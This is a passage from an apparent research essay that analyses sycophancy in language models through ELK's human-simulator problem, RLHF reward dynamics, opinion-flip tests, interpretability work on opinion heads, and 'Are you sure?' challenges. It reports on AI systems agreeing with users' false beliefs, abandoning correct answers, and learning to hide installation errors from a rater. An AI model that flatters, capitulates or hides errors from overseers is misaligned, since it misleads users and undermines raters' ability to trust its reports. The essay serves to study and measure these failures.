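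### A bonus for the pleasanter answer

Suppose the engineer reads a function and gives a probability of 0.7 to "this code has a fault" and 0.3 to "this code is fine". An agent rewarded for matching her best guess answers "fault".

Now suppose that she scores the answers instead, and that one is pleasanter to hear, perhaps because she wrote the function herself. Let her score be the probability she gives to an answer, plus a bonus $w$ if it is the pleasanter one:

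$$S(\text{fault}) = 0.7, \qquad S(\text{fine}) = 0.3 + w.$$

"Fine" gets the higher score when $w$ exceeds 0.4. At $w = 0.5$ it scores 0.8 against 0.7, so an agent that predicts the engineer's approval tells her that the code is fine. She rewards that answer even though she still thinks the code probably has a fault. When $w$ is below 0.4, predicting her belief and predicting her approval give the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one the agent is predicting.

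More generally, if she gives the unwelcome answer a probability $p$ above one half, the pleasanter answer scores higher when the bonus $w$ exceeds $2p - 1$. The bonus must exceed 0.1 when she is 55 per cent sure of a fault and 0.98 when she is 99 per cent sure. With a fixed bonus of 0.5, the agent tells her about faults when she is more than 75 per cent sure of them and reassures her otherwise. Approval-prediction therefore does most damage when the rater is unsure, which is when she most needs the agent's opinion.

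Adding a fixed bonus is a simplification. An engineer who is nearly certain of a fault may find reassurance irritating, in which case the bonus $w$ falls as her confidence $p$ in the fault rises. The bonus can also go to the harsher answer, as when a security reviewer who rewards alarm teaches the agent to report faults in code she thinks is sound.

An honest agent differs from both kinds of predictor. In the table, the honest agent knows the true state of the code, and $w$ is 0.5.

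| The code | Engineer's probability of a fault | Honest agent | Predicts her belief | Predicts her approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty, and she suspects it | 0.7 | Fault | Fault | Fine |
| Sound, but she suspects a fault | 0.7 | Fine | Fault | Fine |
| Faulty, and she has no idea | 0.1 | Fault | Fine | Fine |
| Sound, and she trusts it | 0.1 | Fine | Fine | Fine |

When the engineer suspects a real fault, predicting her belief gives the right answer and predicting her approval doesn't. When she suspects a fault that isn't there, predicting her approval gives the right answer by luck. When the fault is hidden from her, which is the case ELK is about, both predictions are wrong, so we can't use that case to tell a human simulator from a flatterer.

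Approval can also mislead without any bonus. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who compares outcomes by how good she expects them to be based on what she has observed. In one example, an agent installs software and can redirect error messages so they never reach the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the agent either skipped it or hid a failed installation. A rater who thinks the second explanation unlikely prefers this log to one that shows errors, so training on her preferences teaches the agent to hide errors.

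Lang and colleagues prove that this is a general problem when what happened fully determines what the rater observes. They compare a policy that is best only by her estimates with one that is best only in fact. The first must either lead her to overestimate its results more or give up some real value to stop her underestimating them. Here she approves because of a sincere belief, which the agent has produced by controlling what she sees. The code checker can't control what she sees, because it only gives answers. The log example is closer to the SmartVault's search for plans with good-looking footage than to the reporter.

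### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The pleasantness example treats the agent as simply picking the top-scoring answer. RLHF instead shifts an assistant's answers by degrees. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse both the fitting of the preference model and the reinforcement learning that follows. They start from the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

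$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}},$$

where $r$ is the score of an answer. If the engineer's scores are 0.8 for "fine" and 0.7 for "fault", she prefers "fine" in 52.5 per cent of comparisons, a lean that few people would notice.

Idealised reinforcement learning multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training optimises for reward. Suppose the agent originally says "fine" 20 per cent of the time. This rises to 40 per cent at $\beta = 10$ and 97 per cent at $\beta = 50$. If the bonus were 0.3 instead of 0.5, "fine" would score 0.6, and training at $\beta = 50$ would cut its share to about 0.2 per cent. The same training makes the agent more honest when the bonus is just below the threshold and less honest when it is just above.

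Shapira and colleagues prove the general version for users with false beliefs. Training increases agreement on a given prompt exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than the correcting ones, where $r$ is an answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the training pressure. Under light pressure, this means agreement increases when the agreeing answers have the higher average score. If the assistant almost never agreed with the false belief before training, moderate pressure changes it little, because there are few agreeing answers to amplify.

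Preferences also differ from verdicts because their strength matters. Suppose ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Raters prefer nine of them to the correction 60 per cent of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that they prefer it only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement wins nine of the ten comparisons, but light training still moves the assistant towards correction. This is because the Bradley–Terry model sets the difference in scores between agreement and correction equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer agreement, which averages $(9 \times 0.405 - 4.595)/10$, or about $-0.09$. Under Friedl and colleagues' rule, by contrast, only the evaluator's most probable verdict matters.

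### Sycophancy as a learnable mistake

If an evaluator's mistakes follow the user's stated opinion in a way that the agent can learn, then sycophancy falls under Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.1. This is an inference from the theorem, not one of their results.

Suppose users submit functions to the code checker, sometimes adding that they think the function is fine, and a rater judges the agent's answers. When a function has a subtle fault, the rater passes it 10 per cent of the time if the user gave no opinion and 60 per cent of the time if the user called it fine. The agent has found the fault and is practically certain of it. If the user gave no opinion, "fault" earns 0.9 on average. If the user called the function fine, "fine" earns 0.6 and "fault" earns 0.4. The theorem then implies that every robustly capable agent reports the fault in the first case and denies it in the second, although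 it knows the same things about the code in both. An opinion-flip test looks for this pattern.

The agent can learn these mistakes because the opinion is in the prompt. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) separates sycophancy, which it treats as a relation between the content of the prompt and the response, from bias caused by the rater's own state. If a rater passes more code when she is tired, and nothing in the prompt reveals that she is tired, the agent can't adjust its answer to her tiredness case by case, as it can with an opinion in the prompt.

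The definition of a learnable mistake also excludes reasonable deference. It compares the rater's most probable verdict with the most probable truth given the same observations, including the user's opinion. If the user is an expert whose opinion makes it more likely than not that the code is fine, passing it isn't a learnable mistake.

Theorem 5.1 assumes that the evaluator reports a best guess, but its proof needs only a reward for matching $E$ and a kind of case where the most probable value of $E$ differs from the most probable truth. The proof therefore still holds if $E$ is the answer that the rater likes best. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might favour agreement. She may find an agreeing answer more supportive of the user without sharing the user's belief, or she may hold the same misconception. An agent that agrees with the user is predicting her approval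 in the first case and her belief in the second. An agent can learn to predict either, and the theorem covers both, but the theorem doesn't show which one a given chatbot is predicting. Finding out requires cases where the rater privately suspects that the user is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues also observe that such a bias favours agreement with the user, rather than one side of a debate. Raters may prefer agreement both with a user who thinks the code is fine and with one who thinks it is broken. A model trained on both sets of comparisons can learn that agreement is rewarded, whatever the user's opinion.

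The inference can't explain the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models, which had not been trained on raters' judgments. Theorem 5.1 describes agents that collect all the available reward, so it doesn't predict how often an ordinary chatbot will defer. It also assumes that the agent's answer doesn't change the environment that determines the reward. This is reasonable for a single question about code, but less so in a conversation, where a model's answer affects what the user says next. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension of Richens and Everitt's result to settings where decisions do affect the environment.

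The theorem also doesn't explain why a chatbot would agree with a user's mistake on an easy question. If raters know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and mark down "Sydney", an agent that maximises their reward won't agree with a user who says Sydney. A more general lemma in the same paper suggests an explanation. When two goals earn the same reward throughout training, training can produce an agent that pursues either. If the users who stated opinions in training were nearly always right, agreeing with them earned almost as much reward as telling the truth. Developers can separate the two goals by adding prompts in which the user is wrong and rewarding answers that correct the mistake. They can do this for capital cities, but not for faults in code that none of their engineers can find.

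## Agreeing with a user who says "I think the answer is X"

In the usual example of a chatbot behaving like a human simulator, a researcher asks a model a question with a known answer, then asks it again with a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" in front, where B is wrong. If the model answers correctly the first time and says B the second time, it evidently could have given the right answer but gave a person's answer instead. The experiment doesn't show whether the model is following the user, predicting what an absent rater would say, or reacting to the letter B without representing anybody's view.

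### How often a wrong opinion changes the answer

Sharma and colleagues called this behaviour answer sycophancy and measured it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They used questions from TriviaQA, which covers general trivia, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. To keep the user's opinion weak, they had the user name an answer and add "but I'm really not sure". A wrong suggestion still lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent. Meta's LLaMA 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was the most robust. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have kept the design.

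In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put "I believe the right answer is...", always followed by a wrong option, before multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Seven open models of about seven billion parameters agreed with the user 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent. That average includes questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so it isn't the share of correct answers they gave up. A model that picked letters at random would agree with the user a quarter of the time. Three of the seven (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) are pretrained models with no rating stage, so their agreement can't come from predicting what raters like.

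Yao and colleagues avoid the first of these problems by counting only questions that the model answers correctly on its own. They also separate two quantities that an agreement rate combines. The lead is how far the correct option is ahead of the option the user names, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The push is how much the user's sentence reduces the lead. The model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

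If a model gives the correct option 20 times the probability of the user's option, the correct option leads by $\ln 20 \approx 3$. A user's opinion with a push of 2 reduces that lead to 1, so the model keeps its answer. The same opinion would overturn a lead of 1.5. Across the model families that Yao and colleagues tested, post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty but did not reduce the push of a given sentence. The released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base versions, but they still adopted the wrong option on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly.

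Larger commercial developers have not trained the problem away either. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied models that work with images as well as text, and measured sycophancy in the reasoning they write before answering. When the user simply asserted a wrong answer, the rate ranged from 31 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 79 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini.

### How the user phrases the opinion

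The question "Is al dente pasta better than soft pasta?" and the statement "Al dente pasta is better than soft pasta" raise the same issue, but the statement reveals which side the user is on. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) used this difference to measure how phrasing affects sycophancy. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten statements that varied in certainty, in grammatical person and in whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all of them. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded every answer from 0 to 15 for agreement, flattery, avoidance of disagreement and similar traits.

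In *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its own study, answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to statements scored higher by 24 per cent of the scale, or between three and four points. Among the statements, plain claims drew the least sycophancy and "I am convinced" the most, but nearly all of the increase came between the plain claim and "I believe". "I believe" also drew somewhat more sycophancy than "the user believes". The summary suggests that models infer how committed the user is and agree more with committed users.

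Not all other experiments support that explanation. *Talked Out of the Truth* reports nearly the reverse order, with a bare assertion producing the most sycophancy and an expression of conviction producing the least in almost every model. Some of the difference may come from the questions, because Dubois and colleagues chose debatable topics with no answer key and had graders score tone and balance, whereas *Talked Out of the Truth* tested claims about images that could be marked wrong. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yao and colleagues also used factual questions and found that stronger wording from the user swayed models more. Stating an opinion reliably produces more agreement than asking a question, but the effect of stating it more forcefully seems to depend on the model and the task.

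Dubois and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy by rewriting the user's message. In the most effective version, one model turned the user's statement into a question, and a second model answered the question without seeing the user's opinion. This removed most of the sycophancy and worked considerably better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The result suggests that the model had been responding to the user's stated opinion, because a model predicting an absent labeler's belief could still have done so from the question alone.

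### Whose opinion the model follows

If sycophancy were only an effort to please the user, a model should agree much less with the opinion of someone outside the conversation. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing "I believe" to "they believe", which attributed the opinion to a third party such as a professor of computer science. First-person wording produced 13.6 per cent more sycophancy on average. Whose opinion it is therefore matters, but much of the agreement remains when the opinion is a third party's.

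In the same experiment, some users introduced themselves as novices in the subject and others as recognised authorities. The difference was at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. Wang and colleagues found that two of the models' internal states for novices, intermediates and experts largely overlapped, which suggests that the models barely encoded the claimed expertise.

Yao and colleagues found that models do take account of who gives an answer when that source is someone other than the user. They attributed the same wrong answer to the user, to a professor who specialises in the topic, to a stranger, and to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The professor moved the models more than the unreliable stranger did in nearly all comparisons, and base models ranked the sources in much the same order as the post-trained models built from them. But the user's own "I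 insist the answer is..." moved the models more than any other statement, including the professor's. A careful judge would hardly give more weight to an insistent stranger of unknown expertise than to a specialist.

The sentence "One of the listed options is B" expresses no opinion, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of the user's insistence. Much of what looks like deference is therefore priming, in which mentioning an option makes the model more likely to produce it. This is the most awkward result for both interpretations, because priming doesn't depend on anyone's belief or approval. In base models, the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of mentioning the option. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added two to four, while the released Llama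 3.1 models stayed close to their base model.

So these models agree partly because the opinion comes from the user they are talking to, and in some model families this effect is stronger after post-training. But they also follow professors, strangers and stray answer letters, a broader and cruder habit than pleasing a user or simulating a labeler.

### The attention heads that carry the opinion

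Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that bring a user's opinion to the position where the model writes its answer. They studied three open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the most detail, using science and medicine questions that each model answered correctly when no opinion was given but wrongly after the user named a wrong option.

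The attention heads that handle an opinion could be the same ones that pick out an answer. To distinguish the two roles, Chen and colleagues ran every question in three forms. The plain prompt had no opinion, and the deceptive prompt included the user's wrong opinion. The third prompt also had no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so that the right answer moved from, say, D to B. The model's output changes to B in both altered prompts, but an opinion causes the change only in the deceptive one.

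Next, they used activation patching, substituting the internal state from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time, to find where this restored the original answer. For the exchanged letters, patching had almost no effect until layer 17, but for the opinion it began to work at around layer 12. The user's opinion had therefore reached the answer position several layers before the model selected an answer.

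Patching individual heads revealed two groups. The later heads affected both altered prompts and appear to retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give. The earlier heads affected only the deceptive prompt, and Chen and colleagues call them opinion heads. The study kept only questions on which the model had given in to the wrong opinion, and restoring the output of four opinion heads to its plain-prompt value reduced the rate of agreement from 100 per cent to 13.5 per cent. Ablating a single head, which means setting its output to zero, raised accuracy when the prompt included a wrong opinion by up to 44 per cent and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 per cent.

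The opinion heads seem to carry something like a pointer to the option the user prefers, which later layers look up in the prompt. Eight of the top ten heads were the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, so they don't merely track letters. Eight were also the same when the user described an answer without naming it, such as by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Transplanting an opinion head's output into an unrelated question did little to make the model produce the first user's answer, with about a fifth of the effect of transplanting an answer-retrieval head.

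Most of this mechanism is already present in the base model, before any training on ratings. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were also among the strongest in its base model, but their effect was more than twice as large after post-training. The answer-retrieval heads hardly changed. These results come from models of seven to nine billion parameters, and the opinion was spread over more heads in Mistral and Gemma than in Llama. When a user objects without naming an alternative, the model uses a largely different set of heads.

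### The user's belief is already in the prompt

Repeating the answer a user has named is much simpler than what ARC's human simulator does. The simulator has to work out what a labeler would conclude from the video and the action sequence. A chatbot that agrees with "I think the answer is B" doesn't have to infer the user's conclusion, because the user has already stated it.

Christiano and colleagues' penalty on computation relied on the assumption that simulating a human takes more computation than finding the true answer. But when the user states an opinion, copying it takes less, so the penalty would, if anything, encourage sycophancy. So would their proposed penalty on relying on variables that the predictor computes late, because the user's opinion is available from the start. In Llama, the opinion reaches the answer position before the model has retrieved an answer.

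Sycophancy is also easier to remove because the user states the opinion outright. Chen and colleagues recovered many of the right answers by disabling a few attention heads, since the model processes the user's opinion separately from its own knowledge. The human simulator would have to compute the labeler's belief from the same video and actions that the predictor starts with, so there might be no separate opinion to remove.

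It is also unclear how much latent knowledge the sycophantic model has when it answers. The SmartVault's predictor must have inferred the theft to forecast the faked video. Wang and colleagues decoded the answer that Llama favoured at each layer and found that, when the user stated a wrong opinion, a strong preference for the correct option never developed. Their decoding method detects only information that is nearly ready for output, so the correct answer may have been present in another form. Still, the experiments establish only that the model could have answered correctly, not that it had worked out the correct answer and withheld it.

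Chatbots with long-term memory are an intermediate case, because they keep notes about a user from earlier conversations and insert them into the prompts of later ones. Suppose the notes record that a user has practised astrology for twenty years, and the user now asks neutrally whether birth dates predict personality. To agree with the user, the model has to infer what they would think about the question, which is a small step towards simulating a person. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 prompts that paired stored beliefs or traits with neutral questions. The median model let the notes inappropriately shape its answer in 97 per cent of cases. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations that made models fail and kept those. The results do show that a model can align its answer with a belief the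 user hasn't expressed in the conversation. But the model is still inferring the user's outlook, not what someone would conclude from limited evidence.

### What the opinion-flip test misses

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, applied the opinion-flip test to 25 topics with Llama 3 8B Instruct. In one prompt the user says "I think" followed by a claim and asks whether the model agrees, and in another the user does so with the opposite claim. Buchan counted the model as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with both sides more than 60 per cent of the time. It did so on seven topics, including whether cats are better than dogs, where it agreed with the user 93 per cent of the time on average across the seven.

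Testing both sides of a question distinguishes sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90 per cent of the time that books are better than films, but it usually disagreed with users who preferred films, so it consistently favoured books. On plain matters of fact, such as the shape of the Earth, it agreed with the false claim less than 6 per cent of the time.

A model passes the test if its answer is stable, whatever the reason. This seriously limits the test as a check for a human simulator, because a reporter that simulates one fixed labeler gives everyone the same answer. For example, if the labeler believes the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, the reporter will repeat the myth to every user and still pass.

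| Model | Answer to a user who believes the myth | Answer to a user who doubts it | Opinion-flip test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the facts and reports them | False | False | Passes |
| Agrees with the user | True | False | Fails |
| Simulates the fixed labeler | True | True | Passes |

The opinion-flip test detects a sycophant but can't distinguish a human simulator from an honest model. Testing with more users or more forcefully stated opinions wouldn't help, because the simulator's answer doesn't depend on the user. A developer could train a model to pass every such test without learning whether it reports its own best guess or a labeler's.

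An answer key exposes the simulator on this question because the labeler's belief is false, but the standard experiments discard such cases. Yao and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, examine only questions that the model answers correctly when no opinion is present, which makes sense for measuring a user's influence. But a model that simulates a fixed labeler makes the labeler's mistakes on the neutral prompt too, so this filter removes the questions that would reveal it. The filter can remove many questions, since the released models that Yao and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA chose the right option for only 45 to 68 per cent of the neutral questions. Some of their errors may be popular falsehoods picked up from human writing and others may be plain ignorance, and the opinion-flip test can't distinguish the two.

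Detecting a fixed-labeler simulator requires the opposite manipulation, in which the experimenter changes the facts but keeps what the labeler can see the same, as in ARC's comparison between a quiet night and a theft behind a faked feed. An honest reporter's answer changes between the two cases, but the simulator's doesn't. The experimenter must know what happened in each case, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but not for the questions that motivated ELK.

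### A rater who has read the user's opinion

The contrast between a present user and an absent labeler is less sharp in practice, because raters usually see the whole prompt. A rater who reads "I think the answer is X" may reasonably take it as some evidence for X, or be swayed by it for worse reasons. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the better predictors of which answer people preferred, so raters' judgements seem to shift with the user's opinion.

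Take a question with two options, X and Y. Suppose a rater gives X a probability of 0.4 before reading any opinion, and thinks users are twice as likely to name an option when it is correct as when it is wrong. If the user says X, the rater's probability for X becomes

$$\frac{0.4 \times 2}{0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1} = \frac{0.8}{1.4} \approx 0.57.$$

If the user says Y, the rater's probability for X falls to $0.4/(0.4 + 1.2) = 0.25$. A model that faithfully predicts this rater's belief answers X to one user and Y to the other. It fails the opinion-flip test as a sycophantic model would, though it is simulating an absent rater and not trying to please anyone. If the rater had started at 0.1, the probability would reach only 0.18 after the user said X, so the model would answer Y to both users.

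A model that simulates a rater swayed by the user should therefore agree mainly on questions that raters find hard, while a model that follows the user directly should agree mainly where it is unsure itself. Yao and colleagues found that models gave in most often when they favored their own answer by only a small margin. This fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because people and models often find the same questions hard. Telling the two apart would require questions that are easy for the model but hard for its raters.

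Claimed expertise is a better clue. Raters who treat opinions as evidence should give more weight to an authority than to a novice, and a model that predicts those raters should do the same. Wang and colleagues' models treated the two almost the same. Yao and colleagues' models did favour a professor over an unreliable stranger, but so did the base models, which had no rater to simulate. Raters swayed by users' opinions may explain why post-training strengthens deference in some model families, but they can't explain where it comes from.

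## Giving way to a user who asks "Are you sure?"

A user who only asks "Are you sure?" expresses doubt without suggesting another answer, so a model that changes its answer has to find the new one itself. The idea that sycophantic models predict what people believe therefore explains this case less easily than one where the user writes "I think the answer is B" and the model can repeat it.

### The 2023 test and newer versions of it

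Sharma and colleagues challenged five assistants on questions from MMLU, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and two collections of mathematics problems. After each answer, the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and, once the assistant had replied, asked for its final answer. The researchers counted how often an assistant apologised for a right answer, and separately how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made on 98 per cent of questions, a figure that counts apologies rather than changed answers.

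In one example, an assistant correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user objects, it apologises, cites United Nations food data and says the answer is India, although the user has mentioned neither country. Assistants also abandoned answers even though they had stated high confidence in them when asked separately.

Developers have since replaced all five assistants, but newer models still give way. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) used the same challenge on four small open models. OLMo 2 7B opened 80 per cent of its replies to exam questions with a concession and abandoned 19.7 per cent of its right answers. Qwen3 8B abandoned 12.6 per cent of its right answers without conceding first.

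Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They ran each conversation once with the user's challenge and once with that line deleted, and counted only the difference, because models sometimes change an answer just because they are asked again. On 240 short moral scenarios, a mild challenge raised the rate of changed verdicts by 21.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. The rate for Claude Opus 5 did not change. The scenarios have no answer key, so these figures don't show whether the changed verdicts were errors.

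### Why the new answer can't be read off the user's belief

The user in the rice example has shown only that she doubts China. A model could still try to simulate her by reasoning that someone who doubts China probably has India in mind, since India is the second-largest producer. But the model would also answer India if it just ruled out its own first choice, and on a four-option exam question the objection gives it no basis for choosing among the other three options.

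Evidence from attention heads suggests crossing out. Chen and colleagues, who identified the opinion heads that carry a user's stated answer, compared two conversations in which the model first answers correctly and the user then objects, either naming another option or asking "Are you sure?" For each head, they replaced its output after the objection with its output before the objection and measured how far this restored the right answer. When the user named an option, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as in the original one-turn experiments. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four were the same, and the correlation between the heads' effects fell from 0.73 to 0.27.

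Several of the heads that mattered only for the bare challenge carried the model's original right answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer so that another can replace it. The evidence for suppression is indirect, since it rests on decoding the answer from the heads, and it comes from the same small open models. Still, on this account the model works on its own earlier answer, with no sign that it looks up the user's.

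A model that reported this user's state of mind would withdraw its answer and offer nothing in its place. This happens, but not often. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in four styles. Llama 3.2 gave up its answer without settling on another in 8.2 per cent of conversations, and Qwen2.5 did so in 1.4 per cent. When their first answer was right, both models switched to a wrong one in more than 40 per cent of conversations.

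Huang and Zhang's moral scenarios provide a further test because each allows only two verdicts. A user who doubts "acceptable" presumably thinks "wrong", so here a doubt does reveal a belief. A model that predicted the user's belief should therefore treat a challenge as a weaker version of a stated opinion. GPT-5 mini's results fit this: it moved 38.1 points after a fairly confident opposing opinion and 4.7 after a mild challenge. But Haiku 4.5 moved more after the challenge than after the opinion (21.7 points against 13.1), as did Sonnet 4.6 (15.2 against 2.9). Across ten models, the shifts after opinions and after challenges were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.01).

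### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model is predicting approval. People like their objections to be taken seriously, so a model that has learned what raters reward may concede whether or not the objection has merit.

Another is that an objection is evidence. People object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, so a sensible listener who hears an objection should become less confident. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities the model gives to its first and second choices, and let $q_w$ and $q_r$ be how often users object to wrong answers and to right ones. By Bayes' rule, the model should switch to its second choice when

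$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} < \frac{q_w}{q_r}.$$

Suppose users object to 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones, so the ratio on the right is 6. A model that gives China a probability of 0.9 and India 0.05 should keep its answer, though its confidence in China falls to 0.6. A model that gives China 0.7 and India 0.2 should switch, because the objection raises India to 0.48 and lowers China to 0.28.

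In the experiments the user objects to every answer, right or wrong, so the objection gives no information about whether the answer is correct. The model has no way to detect this. A change of answer that counts as an error in the experiments may be a reasonable response to a chatbot's usual users, which is presumably why Sharma and colleagues call the question of when to defer "nuanced".

The third explanation is imitation. People tend to ask "Are you sure?" when something looks wrong, and the usual reply is an apology and a correction. A model trained to continue such conversations may produce the same sequence without estimating whether its answer was wrong. Imitation overlaps with the evidence account, since corrections are common in human text partly because objections are often right. Unlike that account, imitation predicts an apology even when nothing needs correcting.

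| | Conceding pleases | The objection is evidence | Conversations usually go this way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who will read the reply | Should matter | Should not matter | Should matter little |
| How reliable the objector is | Should matter little | Should matter a lot | Should matter as it does in human text |
| Whether the first answer was wrong | Should matter little | Wrong answers should change more, since the model is usually less sure of them | Should matter little |
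| Apology with no change of answer | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |

### Who is objecting, and who will see the reply

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a model that defers to a user's false claim updates on it as it would on any new information in its prompt, but gives it too much weight. They tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on difficult multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the model learned that the user would see its answer and might respond. In another, it learned that only a private grader would see the answer. Both prompts stated that the score depended only on factual correctness.

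A user's wrong claim moved the models by similar amounts whether or not the user would see the reply. The models knew who would see it, since they used that information in a side task where it affected their points. This is good evidence that the models don't work out how to please the reader in each conversation, but weaker evidence against a habit of conceding. If training rewarded concessions for long enough, the habit could persist even when the user won't see the reply.

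The models followed a source much more often as its stated record improved from 20 to 90 per cent correct, and when a professor and the user backed different wrong answers, they more often sided with the professor. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed friend, which the evidence account doesn't predict.

In all of those experiments, the challenge includes a wrong answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested doubt alone only in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, measuring how much it lowered the log-odds of the model's answer. When a user doubted a right answer, the log-odds fell by 3.33 in Llama and 14.05 in Qwen. When a source described as reliable expressed the same doubt, they fell by 4.24 and 22.61. Doubt therefore had more effect when it came from someone likely to be right, as the evidence account predicts.

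Another result from the same two models suggests the opposite. Some users expressed a wish rather than a belief, for example "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. A wish is no evidence that the option is correct, but Llama still gave way 57.7 per cent of the time, about as often as it did to ordinary opinions and doubts (57.4 per cent). Qwen gave way to wishes 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for ordinary opinions and doubts. This is almost purely approval-prediction, unless the models took the wish as an instruction or were primed to choose an option simply because it was mentioned.

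### BASIL and the part of the shift that belongs to the user

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for separating reasonable updating from sycophancy where no answer key exists. Models are asked for probabilities, such as the probability that a negotiation will end in agreement, under three conditions: nobody offers an opinion, a named third party believes the outcome will occur, or the user believes it will. The shift between the first two conditions measures how the model treats an opinion, whoever holds it, and any further shift in the third counts as sycophancy.

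For GPT-4o mini, a third party's opinion raised the log-odds of the outcome by 0.323, and the user's opinion added only 0.075 to that. If the model began at 50 per cent, the third party's opinion would move it to 58 per cent and the user's to about 60. For Llama 3.2 1B, a third party's opinion had little effect, while the user's added 1.163, enough to move the model from 50 per cent to 76. How much of an apparent concession is a response to the user thus depends heavily on the model. Atwell and colleagues also point out that quoting only one outside opinion may hint that the user shares it, so the third-party condition may contain some sycophancy.

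BASIL also checks whether a model's final probability follows from its other stated probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose these imply 0.75. A model that gives 0.80 and rises to 0.90 when the user agrees has moved further from that figure. A model that gives 0.65 and rises to 0.75 has reached the correct figure, but only because its sycophantic shift offset its failure to update enough on the evidence. Atwell and colleagues found both patterns, so a shift towards the user can improve an answer and still be sycophantic.

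Their method would suit the bare challenge well, since an experimenter could compare a model's responses to "I'm not sure that's right" and "my colleague isn't sure that's right". But BASIL tests only stated opinions, and the doubts in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's experiments come either from the user or from sources described as reliable. Neither study therefore measures how much of a plain doubt's effect depends on its coming from the user.

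### The model's own uncertainty

If a model treats objections as evidence, it should yield more when it is less sure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured certainty by asking each question 50 or 100 times and calculating the entropy of the answers. Entropy is 0 bits if every answer is the same and 2 bits if the answers divide evenly among four options. They then asked the model to choose between its original answer and a fifth option that was always wrong.

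On economics questions, seven models switched answers an average of 10.1 per cent of the time when their earlier answers had all agreed, and 37.6 per cent when they had not. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 5.5 and 21.9 per cent. The gap was much smaller on medical diagnosis, at 16.6 against 18.1 per cent. Guo and colleagues call switching under complete certainty "pure sycophancy" and attribute the rest to uncertainty. They compare the two with a distinction in social psychology between conforming to avoid conflict and conforming because one thinks others know better.

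Both labels are too strong. In the main experiments the prompt reads only "Consider this alternative option", which doesn't express anyone's opinion, so a model that switches isn't clearly deferring to anyone. Yielding more when unsure also doesn't rule out approval-seeking, because a fixed preference for conceding, like the engineer's bonus for the pleasanter answer, changes the model's answer mainly when it is unsure.

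Uncertainty has a similar effect when the user names no alternative. Huang and Zhang found that a mild challenge moved models about 36.5 points more on scenarios where their own verdicts were split than on those where all 21 earlier verdicts agreed. But in Lee's experiments, Qwen3 4B abandoned 11.3 per cent of even the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 0.9. For such an answer $p_1/p_2$ is at least 9, so a rational updater would switch only if it thought users objected to wrong answers more than nine times as often as to right ones.

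### Changes towards the right answer and away from it

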